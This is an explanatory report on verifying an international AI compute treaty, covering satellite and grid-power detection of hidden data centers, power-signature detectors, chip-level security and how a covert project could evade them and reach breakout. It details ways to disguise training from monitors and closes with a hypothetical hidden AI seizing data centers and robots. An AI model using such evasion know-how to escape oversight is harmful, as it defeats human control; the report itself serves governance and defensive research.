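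Whether a detection limit of 10 MW is good enough depends on how much training compute the rule allows. At full rated speed, 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the threshold at which the two loosest proposals would ban training. They would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. Satellites could therefore contribute much to enforcing a loose threshold but very little to enforcing a strict one.

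Even a large data center might not be found if its developer deliberately hides it. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months. Vibration sensors can help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be nearby, so they are of little use for searching a whole country.

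A state might also try to hide chips under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider this less likely than an underground site or one disguised as an industrial building. Large training runs need frequent repairs by hand. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Satellites would be most likely to detect an underwater site during construction and maintenance. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and most broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues still recommend watching for such projects, because a rich state that cared more about secrecy than cost might build one.

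### Following purchases and people

A hidden data center leaves records before anyone switches it on. Its owner has to buy chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that it also needs many other specialized components. Suppliers' records of those sales could expose it too. Customs officers could look for a country that imports far more chips than its declared sites need. Banks could report unusual purchases, as they already report suspected money laundering. In the early 2010s, one such report led American investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds.

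Purchase records are most useful for finding hidden data centers that belong to companies, because auditors can examine a company's accounts. A government can pay for chips from a secret budget, and if its own factories make the chips, no foreign customs office will have a record of them.

The other main source is people, such as builders, electricians, equipment sellers and researchers, who may notice something odd about a site. Besides the rewards for informants described earlier, Scher and colleagues propose routinely interviewing such people and monitoring the black market in chips. They also suggest sting operations, in which police pose as buyers or sellers. Rewards can be very large. Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who received $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million to settle the case.

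Whether anyone comes forward depends on how many people know and how much they fear the consequences. Suppose 50 people know about a company's hidden project and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. If fear of a police state cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the figure falls to 5%. These numbers are illustrative, but they fit the Iraqi and Soviet cases.

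Intelligence agencies can look for a project without waiting for an informant. Scher suggests that they first identify the people and organizations most likely to do forbidden research, then use agents and intercepted communications, as they have against secret weapons programs. He expects AI research to be harder to find than those programs, because its only easily noticed inputs are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few chips.

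### Training spread over many small sites

Developers normally put the chips for a training run in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Newer methods let separate sites do more of the work on their own and exchange updates less often. A developer could then divide a forbidden run among many sites, each too small for the authorities to register or spot in satellite images. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models this approach and finds it feasible at extra cost.

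That finding is an extrapolation for very large runs. The largest published run of the kind Rahman modeled used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's limit. Rahman is confident that such training could cross the thresholds in existing laws and proposals, but much less sure of the exact cost above 10^26 FLOP.

MIRI's team, which includes Rahman, changed its draft treaty in response. The original registration rule covered any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, as well as smaller groups that worked together over a network, so spreading a run across unregistered sites was already illegal. But an inspector who found one small site might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger project.

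The original rule also set no limit on memory. In this kind of training, the memory at each site limits the size of the model, and some chips have much more memory than others of the same speed. A site could therefore stay under the limit on computing power and still help train a much larger model than the drafters intended. The revised draft also requires registration above 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An ordinary research workstation or a standard server with eight H100s falls well below that.

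MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) estimated that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of a secret run and require five times as many sites. Rahman's paper in May estimated an extra cost of about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP, also with about five times as many sites. The extra sites may matter more than the money, because each one needs equipment and maintenance and gives more people a chance to notice it.

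Rahman also rated the other countermeasures. The ratings are judgments, not measurements.

| Measure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
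| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four together. Whistleblower programs work even with chips people already own, many of which cannot support location checks. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants who report violations of the chip export rules. Rahman proposes a similar program for unauthorized training.

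Tracking spending is less useful under a strict limit. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a distributed training run just above MIRI's limit would cost less than $2 million, which many companies could spend without attracting attention.

### Looking for hidden chips on the electricity grid

Even a small site uses a noticeable amount of electricity. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) examines a site with 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered. The servers draw about 16 kW, and cooling raises the total to about 26 kW, about as much as 20 American homes use.

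That is far too much for an ordinary household meter, so Parshall concentrates on businesses. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average. Most businesses close at night, and their average use is only about half their peak, while a training site runs around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six averaged more than 90% of their peak in a typical month. If the same share held for the roughly 492,000 American buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to check. The sample was mostly universities and public buildings, so the true number could be quite different.

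Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic, arguing that even a site of 100 H100-equivalents would be lost among millions of mid-size customers, some of which also run equipment day and night. Parshall's figures suggest such steady use is rarer than they assume, at least for a site with its own meter. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States record electricity use at least hourly, so a large part of the data needed for a search already exists.

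Parshall also tested whether faster meters could detect training from the way its power use rises and falls with each step. He added recordings of real training jobs to measurements from two research campuses. The signal was often clear at a building's meter but harder to find further up the grid. False alarms are a more serious obstacle. The United States has about 200,000 feeder lines, which carry power from substations to customers. One false alarm a day on each line would add up to six million a month nationwide.

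Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. The public utility in Chelan County, Washington, had identified 28 unauthorized cryptocurrency mines by March 2018 and shut down 19. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s, and Parshall estimates that a typical grower used about as much power as a 16-chip site. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and compared the power entering parts of its network with the amount customers paid for. It says smart meters reduced theft by more than 80%, though theft was already falling before the network comparisons began.

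Nearly all these cases involved stolen power or businesses on household accounts, which gave the utility its own reason to investigate. A hidden data center whose operator paid the bills on a commercial account would cost the utility nothing and would not show up in BC Hydro's comparison, so somebody would have to order the utility to look for it.

Such an order raises a privacy problem, because electricity records can reveal when people are at home and some of what they do there. Sacramento's utility sent lists of high-use customers to the police on 90 occasions. According to court filings in a lawsuit over the practice, the monthly use that put a customer on the list fell from 7,000 kWh in 2014 to 2,800 kWh in 2023. The lower threshold averages 3.8 kW, about a seventh of what a 16-chip site would use. A search for data centers could expand in the same way once the system existed.

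Parshall notes that American law protects businesses less strictly than homes against such searches, but does not try to settle the legal questions. A law could exclude household records altogether without much hindering inspectors, as long as they were looking for sites of 16 chips. This safeguard would weaken if better training methods forced regulators to look for smaller sites, because a single H100 with its cooling uses about 1.6 kW, not much more than the average American home.

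### How many buildings would inspectors have to visit?

A hidden site is harder to spot if it shares a meter with a larger business. Parshall assumes that the authorities would notice a hidden site that used at least a fifth of the business's electricity. Under that assumption, about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 chips, and inspectors could visit some of them at random. Evidence at one hidden site could lead inspectors to the others, so they would not have to find every one at random.

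Suppose there are k hidden sites among N candidates. If inspectors visit half the candidates, each hidden site has a 50% chance of escaping, and all of them escape with a probability of 0.5^k. To reduce that probability to 5%, inspectors need a total number of visits, n, of about

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

Parshall estimates that completing a run of 10^26 FLOP within two years would take about 131 hidden sites of 16 chips. With N = 235,000, the formula gives about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year, for a 95% chance of finding at least one site. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take only 13 sites, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so either program is conceivable for a large country.

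Smaller forbidden runs are harder to catch with random inspections. At MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, one or two hidden sites might be enough, and the formula then gives more than 90,000 visits a year. Random inspections could help enforce a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but could not realistically enforce MIRI's limit.

A violator who used a few large sites would struggle to hide them, because few businesses use enough electricity to mask one. A site capable of 10^27 FLOP in two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW. Parshall counts only about fifty industrial sites in the United States that could hide such a load, and inspectors could visit them all.

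The basic calculation assumes that inspectors know the size of the hidden sites and never overlook one during a visit. If either assumption is wrong, they need to make more visits a year.

| Assumption | Run of 10^26 FLOP | Run of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors know the size of the sites and never miss one | 2,649 | 24,112 |
| A visit to a hidden site succeeds 75% of the time | 3,532 | 32,149 |
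| A visit to a hidden site succeeds 50% of the time | 5,297 | 48,224 |
| Inspectors do not know the size of the sites | 6,748 | 39,966 |

The number of hidden sites is even more uncertain. The figure of 131 assumes that the violator ignores the memory limit. If every site stayed within the limit, Parshall estimates that the run would need 298 sites, and inspectors would need only about 1,170 visits a year. Rahman's original model, which Parshall revised, gives about 4,700 sites for a run of the same size, in which case about 75 visits a year would be enough. MIRI argued that nobody could keep such a project secret, but it assumed tens of thousands of sites, and its argument is much weaker if 131 are enough. Parshall thinks one or two technicians could maintain 131 sites, although electricians and the host businesses' own staff might also notice the equipment.

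### When the state is hiding the project

Parshall's method also assumes that hidden sites draw power from the public grid and that inspectors can trust the meters. Both assumptions are reasonable for a government checking its own companies, though a few companies generate their own electricity.

A government that is hiding its own project can change power readings before foreign inspectors see them, because it owns or regulates the utilities. It can also build a separate power supply, and it decides which buildings foreigners may enter. Other countries could ask to install their own meters, but in a country the size of the United States they would have to cover about 200,000 feeder lines.

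Rivals have also never allowed each other random inspections on the necessary scale. Under their last nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Parshall's more favorable case requires almost 150 times as many. Foreign inspectors would therefore need tips to choose their targets. Tips can take about a decade or longer to arrive, as they did with the Iraqi and Soviet weapons programs.

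## Can a declared data center be shown to follow the rules?

Inspectors at a declared data center know where the chips are, but they cannot see what the chips are computing. An owner who claims to be serving customers might be training a forbidden model. The owner could show what it is computing by giving inspectors access to its code, data and model weights. But companies do not want rivals to see these, and governments do not want foreigners to know how their armies and intelligence agencies use AI.

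At a declared data center, inspectors have to establish that the owner did the work it reported, that this work follows the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and four colleagues, describes six layers of evidence, each of which should eventually be able to verify compliance by itself. Three layers are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think violators could probably get round the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of open problems.

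The six layers are meant for work that uses thousands of chips for months. Two thousand H100s running at full speed for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training. Enforcing a threshold as strict as MIRI's would therefore require more precision than the team expects from sensors outside the chip.

| Method | What it can show | What inspectors must trust | Readiness | Main cost |
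|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning part of the work | The declared code and data produced the declared result | The chips that do the rerun | A few experiments | Extra computing and a secure site |
| Accounting for chip time | No large undeclared job ran | Meters and estimates of efficiency | Unsolved technical problems | Meters, plus help for honest owners who look inefficient |
| Power sensors | What kind of work the chips did | The sensors and their calibration | Tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites | From one meter per site to one per chip |
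| Network taps | Traffic between chips fits the declared work | Devices that both sides have examined | Proposals | Up to one device per chip |
| Security features in the chip | Which code and data the chip used | The chip's designer and manufacturer | On sale, but probably not secure enough | Possibly replacing millions of chips |
| Cameras and inspectors | Nobody has moved or altered the chips | Cameras, seals and staff | Available now | Labor |
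| Switching chips off | The chips do no work at all | Seals, cameras and meters | Available now | Idle hardware |

### Rerunning part of a training run

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout its training. Inspectors can use these to check a run without repeating all of it:

1. The developer submits its training code, data and checkpoints to a secure computing facility.
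2. Inspectors pick pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random.
3. They load the earlier checkpoint onto chips they trust, repeat the recorded training, and compare the result with the later checkpoint.

If a share f of the recorded segments is false and inspectors check m of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^m

Suppose 1% of the segments are false. Inspectors who check 100 segments have a 63% chance of finding a false one, and those who check 300 have a 95% chance. If the full run has 10,000 segments, 300 checks repeat only 3% of the computation. But if only 0.1% of the segments are false, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance, or about 30% of the run. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that need little computation, which inspectors can apply to every segment.

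A matching rerun shows that the training record is reproducible, but the developer could still have invented the record afterwards. To guard against this, an agreement could require training to start from random parameters and use the data in a random order. Inspectors could also test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data that the record says was used just before it. Researchers have tried these safeguards in only a few experiments. Random hardware behavior can also make a rerun of honest training differ slightly from the original, although in some experiments these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

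Koopmanschap and Barten find this method in only three of the eight proposals they compare. Miotti et al. and Al Ramiah et al. both propose compute thresholds, but neither proposal includes rerunning or any technical monitoring of what chips do.

### How to inspect a model without taking it

The inspectors need chips that the developer cannot tamper with, and the developer needs to know that the inspectors will not take its model. Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and operate the computers, while the developer controls the exits, blocks outside communication and watches what the operators carry. A whole model can go into the cluster, but only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" can come out.

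*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) proposes a data center that rival states have jointly verified, together with special verification hardware inside ordinary data centers. This hardware would do one narrow job, which should make it easier for both sides to examine than a full AI chip. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data center computing today, but they forecast that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible, using equipment that nobody has built yet. They assumed difficult conditions, including fast progress in methods and efficient training across scattered sites.

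Rivals would also have to trust the special hardware. In *Part III* of a series on such devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that two blocs each make a processor and that the device lock itself if the two disagree. They hope the duplication would add little to the cost of an AI chip, for example by raising the overhead from 5% to 10%. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they sampled one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, by the same formula as for false training records.

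### Accounting for every chip-hour

Rerunning can show that the declared work is genuine, but not that the chips were idle the rest of the time. Inspectors therefore count the hours each chip was active and subtract the hours that the declared work needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the declared work explains only 6.5 million, the owner has to account for the other 700,000. To calculate how many chip-hours the declared work needed, inspectors have to estimate utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the skill of the engineers. If inspectors guess too low, they may overlook hidden work, and if they guess too high, they may accuse an honest owner.

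Metering a data center's electricity is not enough to rule out hidden work, because the energy a chip uses per operation depends on the kind of calculation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this effect on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, the power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is measured for the declared kind of calculation, and chips do some other kinds faster. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work and impose further restrictions, the maximum hidden work fell to 5.9% of capacity.

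These are cautious upper bounds, so the actual capacity for hidden work may be smaller. But if 5.9% of capacity were also unexplained at a site with 10,000 H100s, that would amount to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a month. This would exceed MIRI's limit, but it would be only 0.15% of a 10^27 FLOP run.

### Telling training from inference by power draw

Power measurements reveal more about the kind of work a data center is doing than about the amount. In most large training runs, a site's power use rises and falls about once a second, as thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results. Inference usually lacks this steady rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

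*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows the rhythm of a training run's power use even when that rhythm drifts. In simulated five-minute recordings, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the recordings without a large training run. The power meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. It also has to sit between the chips and any equipment that smooths the site's power use.

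A 1% false alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every site, so the team also combined each day's recordings. Combining them helped most against operators trying to hide. Only one of eight kinds of disguise seriously weakened the detector, and the strongest version of that disguise evaded detection in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. With a full day of recordings, the detector still caught 87% of those runs, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In small experiments, this disguise also required 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

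The study's main weakness is its simulation. Kimpson and colleagues based the training half on published measurements, but they designed the inference half themselves and have not checked it against a working site. The detector also responds to any similar rhythm, which bulk testing of a finished model can produce. It detects only training in which the chips work in step. If a site is allowed to fine-tune models, the rhythm is legitimate and does not show the size of the run.

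So far, real measurements for this purpose come mostly from single chips. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI, and distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28–69%. An improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%.

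A cheaper option is to read the counters already built into Nvidia's chips. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari did this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), taking nine readings a second without slowing the chips. Their method was about 98% accurate on average but 43% accurate in the hardest case, according to Gargiulo and Kulp. But the owner's software reports these readings, so inspectors cannot rely on them alone.

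*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) trained a detector to recognize permitted work and flag everything else. In tests on one H200 GPU, the detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them, because a large training run would trigger alarms on many chips at once.

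This detector's reliability depends on its reference recordings of permitted work. If the recordings omit a permitted task, the detector may raise alarms almost constantly, which at least reveals the fault. If they contain training, the detector can miss hidden training without any warning. Inspectors can test it on known training work, but this does not expose every fault.

### Network taps and security inside the chip

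A network tap copies some of the data passing between servers so that inspectors can compare it with what the declared work should produce. The links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, which is too much to store in full, so a tap can keep only a small random sample. Links between individual chips are about ten times faster, and tapping them would require redesigning some of the data center's most advanced hardware. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect this raw evidence without relying on a processor that both sides trust, but leaves it to other methods to determine whether the work was legal.

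Security features inside the chip could provide the most precise evidence. A chip would run only approved system software, which would sign a certificate identifying the code and data that produced each result. Britain's AI Security Institute has already used some of the necessary technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot project with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

Protecting such features against a hostile government is much harder, especially when the government's own companies design or make the chips. In 2024, researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in comparable technologies from Intel and AMD. Companies often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

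### Cameras, inspectors and idle chips

The inspectors who count a site's chips could also visit during construction to check that the building has no hidden rooms. They could protect the owner's secrets by reading monitoring devices on site under supervision, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of having the devices transmit data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as ready for use, but warns that they are labor-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. Cameras and resident inspectors could partly fill that gap by detecting anyone who moves a server or tampers with a sensor, but they could not detect a change in the software.

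The surest method is to switch chips off, which inspectors can confirm with seals, cameras and a meter without learning any secrets. The owner loses the use of the hardware, which would have cost about $300 million for 10,000 H100s. Baker and colleagues suggest temporary shutdowns when explanations and closer investigation do not resolve ambiguous evidence. An agreement that began before the better tools were ready might have to shut down any large group of chips whose work inspectors could not check.

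### When training and inference look alike

Methods that classify a data center's work as training or inference depend on the two being separate. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, combines them. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference, so detecting inference with a sensor does not always rule out training.

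Reinforcement learning also makes records harder to check. The model produces its own data during training, so nobody can fix a random order for the data in advance, which is one of the safeguards against fake records. Inspectors would have to examine how the model generated the data instead.

Inspectors can check inference by rerunning a random sample of requests to see whether the declared model gives the same answers. This needs little extra computing, but the owner has to store customers' requests, which may be as sensitive as the model.

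Checks would be easier under a simpler rule that allowed a site to run only a fixed list of finished models. Inspectors would need to confirm only that the chips run nothing else. They would not have to measure how much training took place, because any training would be a violation. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods suggests going further, with chips that can run models but not train them. Today's inference chips would probably be inefficient for training, but a determined government might still train models on them, so designers would have to block training deliberately.

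Even a perfect ban on training would not cover dangerous uses of a permitted model, such as running thousands of copies to do AI research. Enforcing a rule against such uses would require inspectors to examine the models' tasks and answers, including those from military and intelligence work.

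## How far could a hidden project get before it was stopped?

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to reach a forbidden ability, counted from the moment it starts cheating. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it means the time a country needs to make enough material for one bomb. Inspectors do not have to prevent every secret project, as long as

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

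Suppose breakout takes 36 months. If the authorities need 20 months to find the project and another 12 to act, they stop it with four months to spare. If a better training method then cuts breakout to 24 months, the project finishes eight months before they can stop it, even though the authorities are as fast as before.

Responding takes time because governments have to check the evidence, agree on what it means, and get the chips switched off, perhaps against the wishes of the state that owns them. In the Megaspeed smuggling case, about two years passed between the start of the American investigation and the blacklisting, even though the US government did not need any other government's approval. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the AI Futures Project's plan explains in detail how to make computing visible but contains no real procedures for making decisions. Without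 such procedures, nobody can say how long a response would take.

### How many chips could stay hidden?

One MIRI author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under MIRI's proposed agreement, but stresses that nobody knows. Owners might hide chips before the agreement starts. They might also buy many gaming cards and modify them for AI, though the author thinks inspectors would probably notice this. The number of unmonitored chips should then fall as some wear out and investigators find others.

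The AI Futures Project made a more formal estimate for its *AI 2040* scenario. It assumes that China competently diverts chips, starting a year before an agreement, and that the United States competently carries out its side of the plan. China could then obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader's comment on the project's follow-up post puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, though a reply pointed out that this figure does not yet account for later detection.

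The two estimates are closer than they look. *AI 2040* projects that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 0.1% to 1.4% of that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The same shares of the roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025 would be 20,000 to 280,000, well within MIRI's range. If the world's stock keeps growing, more chips will stay hidden under an agreement that starts later, even if inspectors find the same percentage.

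Both estimates depend on very thorough tracking. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because they sit in enormous data centers or appear in sellers' customer records. Epoch AI has matched only about 15% to a building using public sources alone, so the authorities would need the sellers' records and the owners' cooperation. Smuggling is another reason for caution, since Juniewicz's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3% of the world's compute, twice the top of the *AI 2040* range. However, those chips have many owners, and a government would have to collect them without anyone noticing.

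Electricity use makes the largest stocks of AI chips hard to hide. At roughly 1 kW per H100-equivalent, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need about 1.5 GW, although newer chips use less power for the same work. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* found that an open national project could probably supply 7.4 GW to a single site without much difficulty. A secret project could not build a site that large without attracting attention. To keep each site below the 10 MW at which data centers start to become recognizable in satellite images, it would have to divide 1.5 million H100-equivalents among about 150 sites.

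### What could the hidden chips train?

The most that a group of chips can do is

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

An H100 has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. At 40% utilization, it performs about 4 × 10^14 useful ones. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so 10,000 chips could perform

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 = 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in one year | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
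|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (MIRI author's low guess) | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 500,000 (MIRI author's high guess) | 6.3 × 10^27 | 1½ hours | 2 months |
| 1.5 million (*AI 2040* median) | 1.9 × 10^28 | Half an hour | 19 days |

Even the smallest stock of hidden chips could exceed MIRI's training limit of 10^24 FLOP within days and the limit of 10^25 FLOP proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues within a month. Exceeding the limit of 10^27 FLOP in two other proposals would take years with 10,000 hidden chips, but not with 500,000.

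According to *AI 2027*, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand hidden chips could do six times as much in a year. Leading companies rarely disclose the size of their latest training runs, but their hardware gives a rough idea of their capacity. At the end of 2025, xAI had about as much computing power as Juniewicz thinks smugglers had brought into China. Using all of it on a single run for a year would have taken xAI to about 8 × 10^27 FLOP. A covert project at the top of MIRI's range would have about three-quarters of xAI's capacity at that time.

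These totals are upper limits, reached only if every chip works on the same run all year. A real project would also need chips for experiments and for running its models, and would lose some efficiency by spreading the work over many sites.

Exceeding a compute threshold is also much easier than reaching the ability it is meant to prevent. DeepSeek-R1 took four times the compute MIRI would allow and is not a superintelligence. A violator with 10,000 chips could exceed MIRI's limit in three days, but its breakout time might still be many years. Strict thresholds are meant to leave this margin so that investigators have time to find a project after its first violation.

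### How *AI 2040* models a covert project

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes a branch in which China secretly continues toward superintelligence while officially taking part in the agreement. The reasoning behind it has four main steps:

1. **Count the diverted chips.** The branch gives the covert project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the median estimate. Of the world's 200 million, about half are doing AI research.
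2. **Convert the shortage into lost speed.** The team estimates that with a tenth of the compute, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI would unfold six times more slowly. Its 80% interval runs from 3.5 to eight times.
3. **Add what the project learns from others.** The project can use the methods that legal developers publish, except those that need more chips than it has.
4. **Allow for detection.** The project wins only if it stays hidden and also advances fast enough. The scenario puts the chance of both at less than 10%, according to a passage that a reader quoted on AI Futures Project's blog.

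In Alexander's summary, the hidden chips would take "somewhere north of a decade" to produce an intelligence explosion. One reader was baffled that the covert project would need until about 2044, by the reader's calculation, when the scenario's unrestricted race reaches superintelligence in 2031, only about a year after the pause begins. The reply was that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it.

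A simplified calculation can check the second step. Suppose a leading laboratory with 10 million H100-equivalents for research would have finished in one year, and a covert project has 500,000, a twentieth as many. If each tenfold reduction in computing power makes the work take six times as long, the covert project needs about ten years, or between five and 15 across the team's range. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents, it needs a little over four years. The reassuring ten-year estimate therefore depends heavily on how many chips China hides. The calculation leaves out borrowed research, which would speed up the project, and broken chips, which would slow it down.

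A long breakout time also means that detection does not have to be very reliable. If investigators have the same independent chance of finding the project each year, a 21% yearly chance gives them a 90% chance of finding it within ten years. If the project needs only four years, they need a 44% yearly chance to have the same 90% chance of finding it in time. In practice, the risk of exposure would probably be highest at the start, while people are moving chips and building sites, and lower once the project is running.

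The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that considerable uncertainty remains. Its estimate of a sixfold slowdown is uncertain mainly because the team does not know how fast AI software is improving today. The team hopes that better technology, mainly reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that can search private records without revealing them, will eventually make secret projects much easier to expose. Neither is ready for this use, and the team thinks lie detectors could be dangerous if a single company or government controls them.

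The blog reader who quoted the 10% figure objected that a covert project could be worthwhile for China even if it failed, because the agreement would slow the United States in the meantime. That is a good reason to expect more attempts, but it does not make each attempt more likely to succeed.

### What slows the project down, and what helps it

A project with few chips has to choose between testing more ideas and training a larger model. Researchers at a legal laboratory can do both at once and discuss the results with outsiders.

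The project also loses chips that it cannot easily replace. If 10% failed each year, only about 35% would still work after ten years. Failure rates over that long are poorly known. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* thought most chips break after about five years of use, while the MIRI author was not aware of good estimates. IFP, a think tank, notes that older generations of chips were used to train frontier models for roughly four years. Companies then have better chips to switch to, so the old ones may still work, and a covert project could keep using them until they failed.

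Secrecy adds further delays because managers cannot recruit openly, order parts in bulk or bring in an outside specialist when something goes wrong. Hiring more people would speed up the research but also create more potential informants.

A hidden project could start from open-weight models and everything published before the agreement. If legal development continues, it could also use new papers and distill or steal new models. In the *AI 2040* scenario, legal developers resume larger training runs in January 2030, once they are confident that nobody can steal the weights. *AI 2040* says the date could slip, but its plan depends on the parties eventually agreeing on whether theft is possible. It also calls for better ways to estimate how much a project could gain from distillation.

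AI that can do research would help a covert project most, because it would replace the staff who are hardest to recruit in secret. Running it would leave fewer chips for training and experiments. But a project that begins with a model almost able to automate AI research has much less left to do than one that begins with today's models. This is a strong reason to start an agreement early, as MIRI's author also argues.

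### Could a small stock be enough?

Kokotajlo and his colleagues think a covert project would be limited mainly by its share of the world's compute. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him, Kokotajlo thinks that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could require owners to declare, and that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with legal projects.

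Critics fear that somebody will find a method so efficient that this share no longer matters. One reader assumed that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, close to the peak speed of one H100. At that rate, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run more than a million minds at human speed, or fewer minds much faster. Nobody knows how to write such a program, and the brain's true computing power is uncertain, but the hidden stock would be ample if AI methods ever became as efficient as the brain. The reader also asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering methods that everyone else had agreed not to develop.

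How far a hidden project could get depends partly on whether legal developers keep advancing. If they do, the project has to overtake them to gain a decisive advantage, and its small share of compute is a serious handicap. If they have stopped, it only has to reach a fixed level of ability, and even slow progress will eventually get it there. One reply in the *AI 2040* discussion described a hypothetical project with 100,000 hidden chips during a complete halt. By 2040, that project might have made its methods 10 to 100 times more efficient and be a few years from fully automating AI research, while governments were still negotiating how to restart development.

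The participant who had suggested such a halt, along with dismantling the factories that make AI chips, was less worried. They thought spies would have a better than 70% chance of discovering the project, and that it would be unable to buy new chips as its old ones wore out. A superintelligence might also need robots and factories before it could overpower anyone, and these would be easy to spot in a world that had given up advanced computing. In *AI 2040*, by contrast, huge data centers and a robot economy already exist, and a hidden AI could try to seize them.

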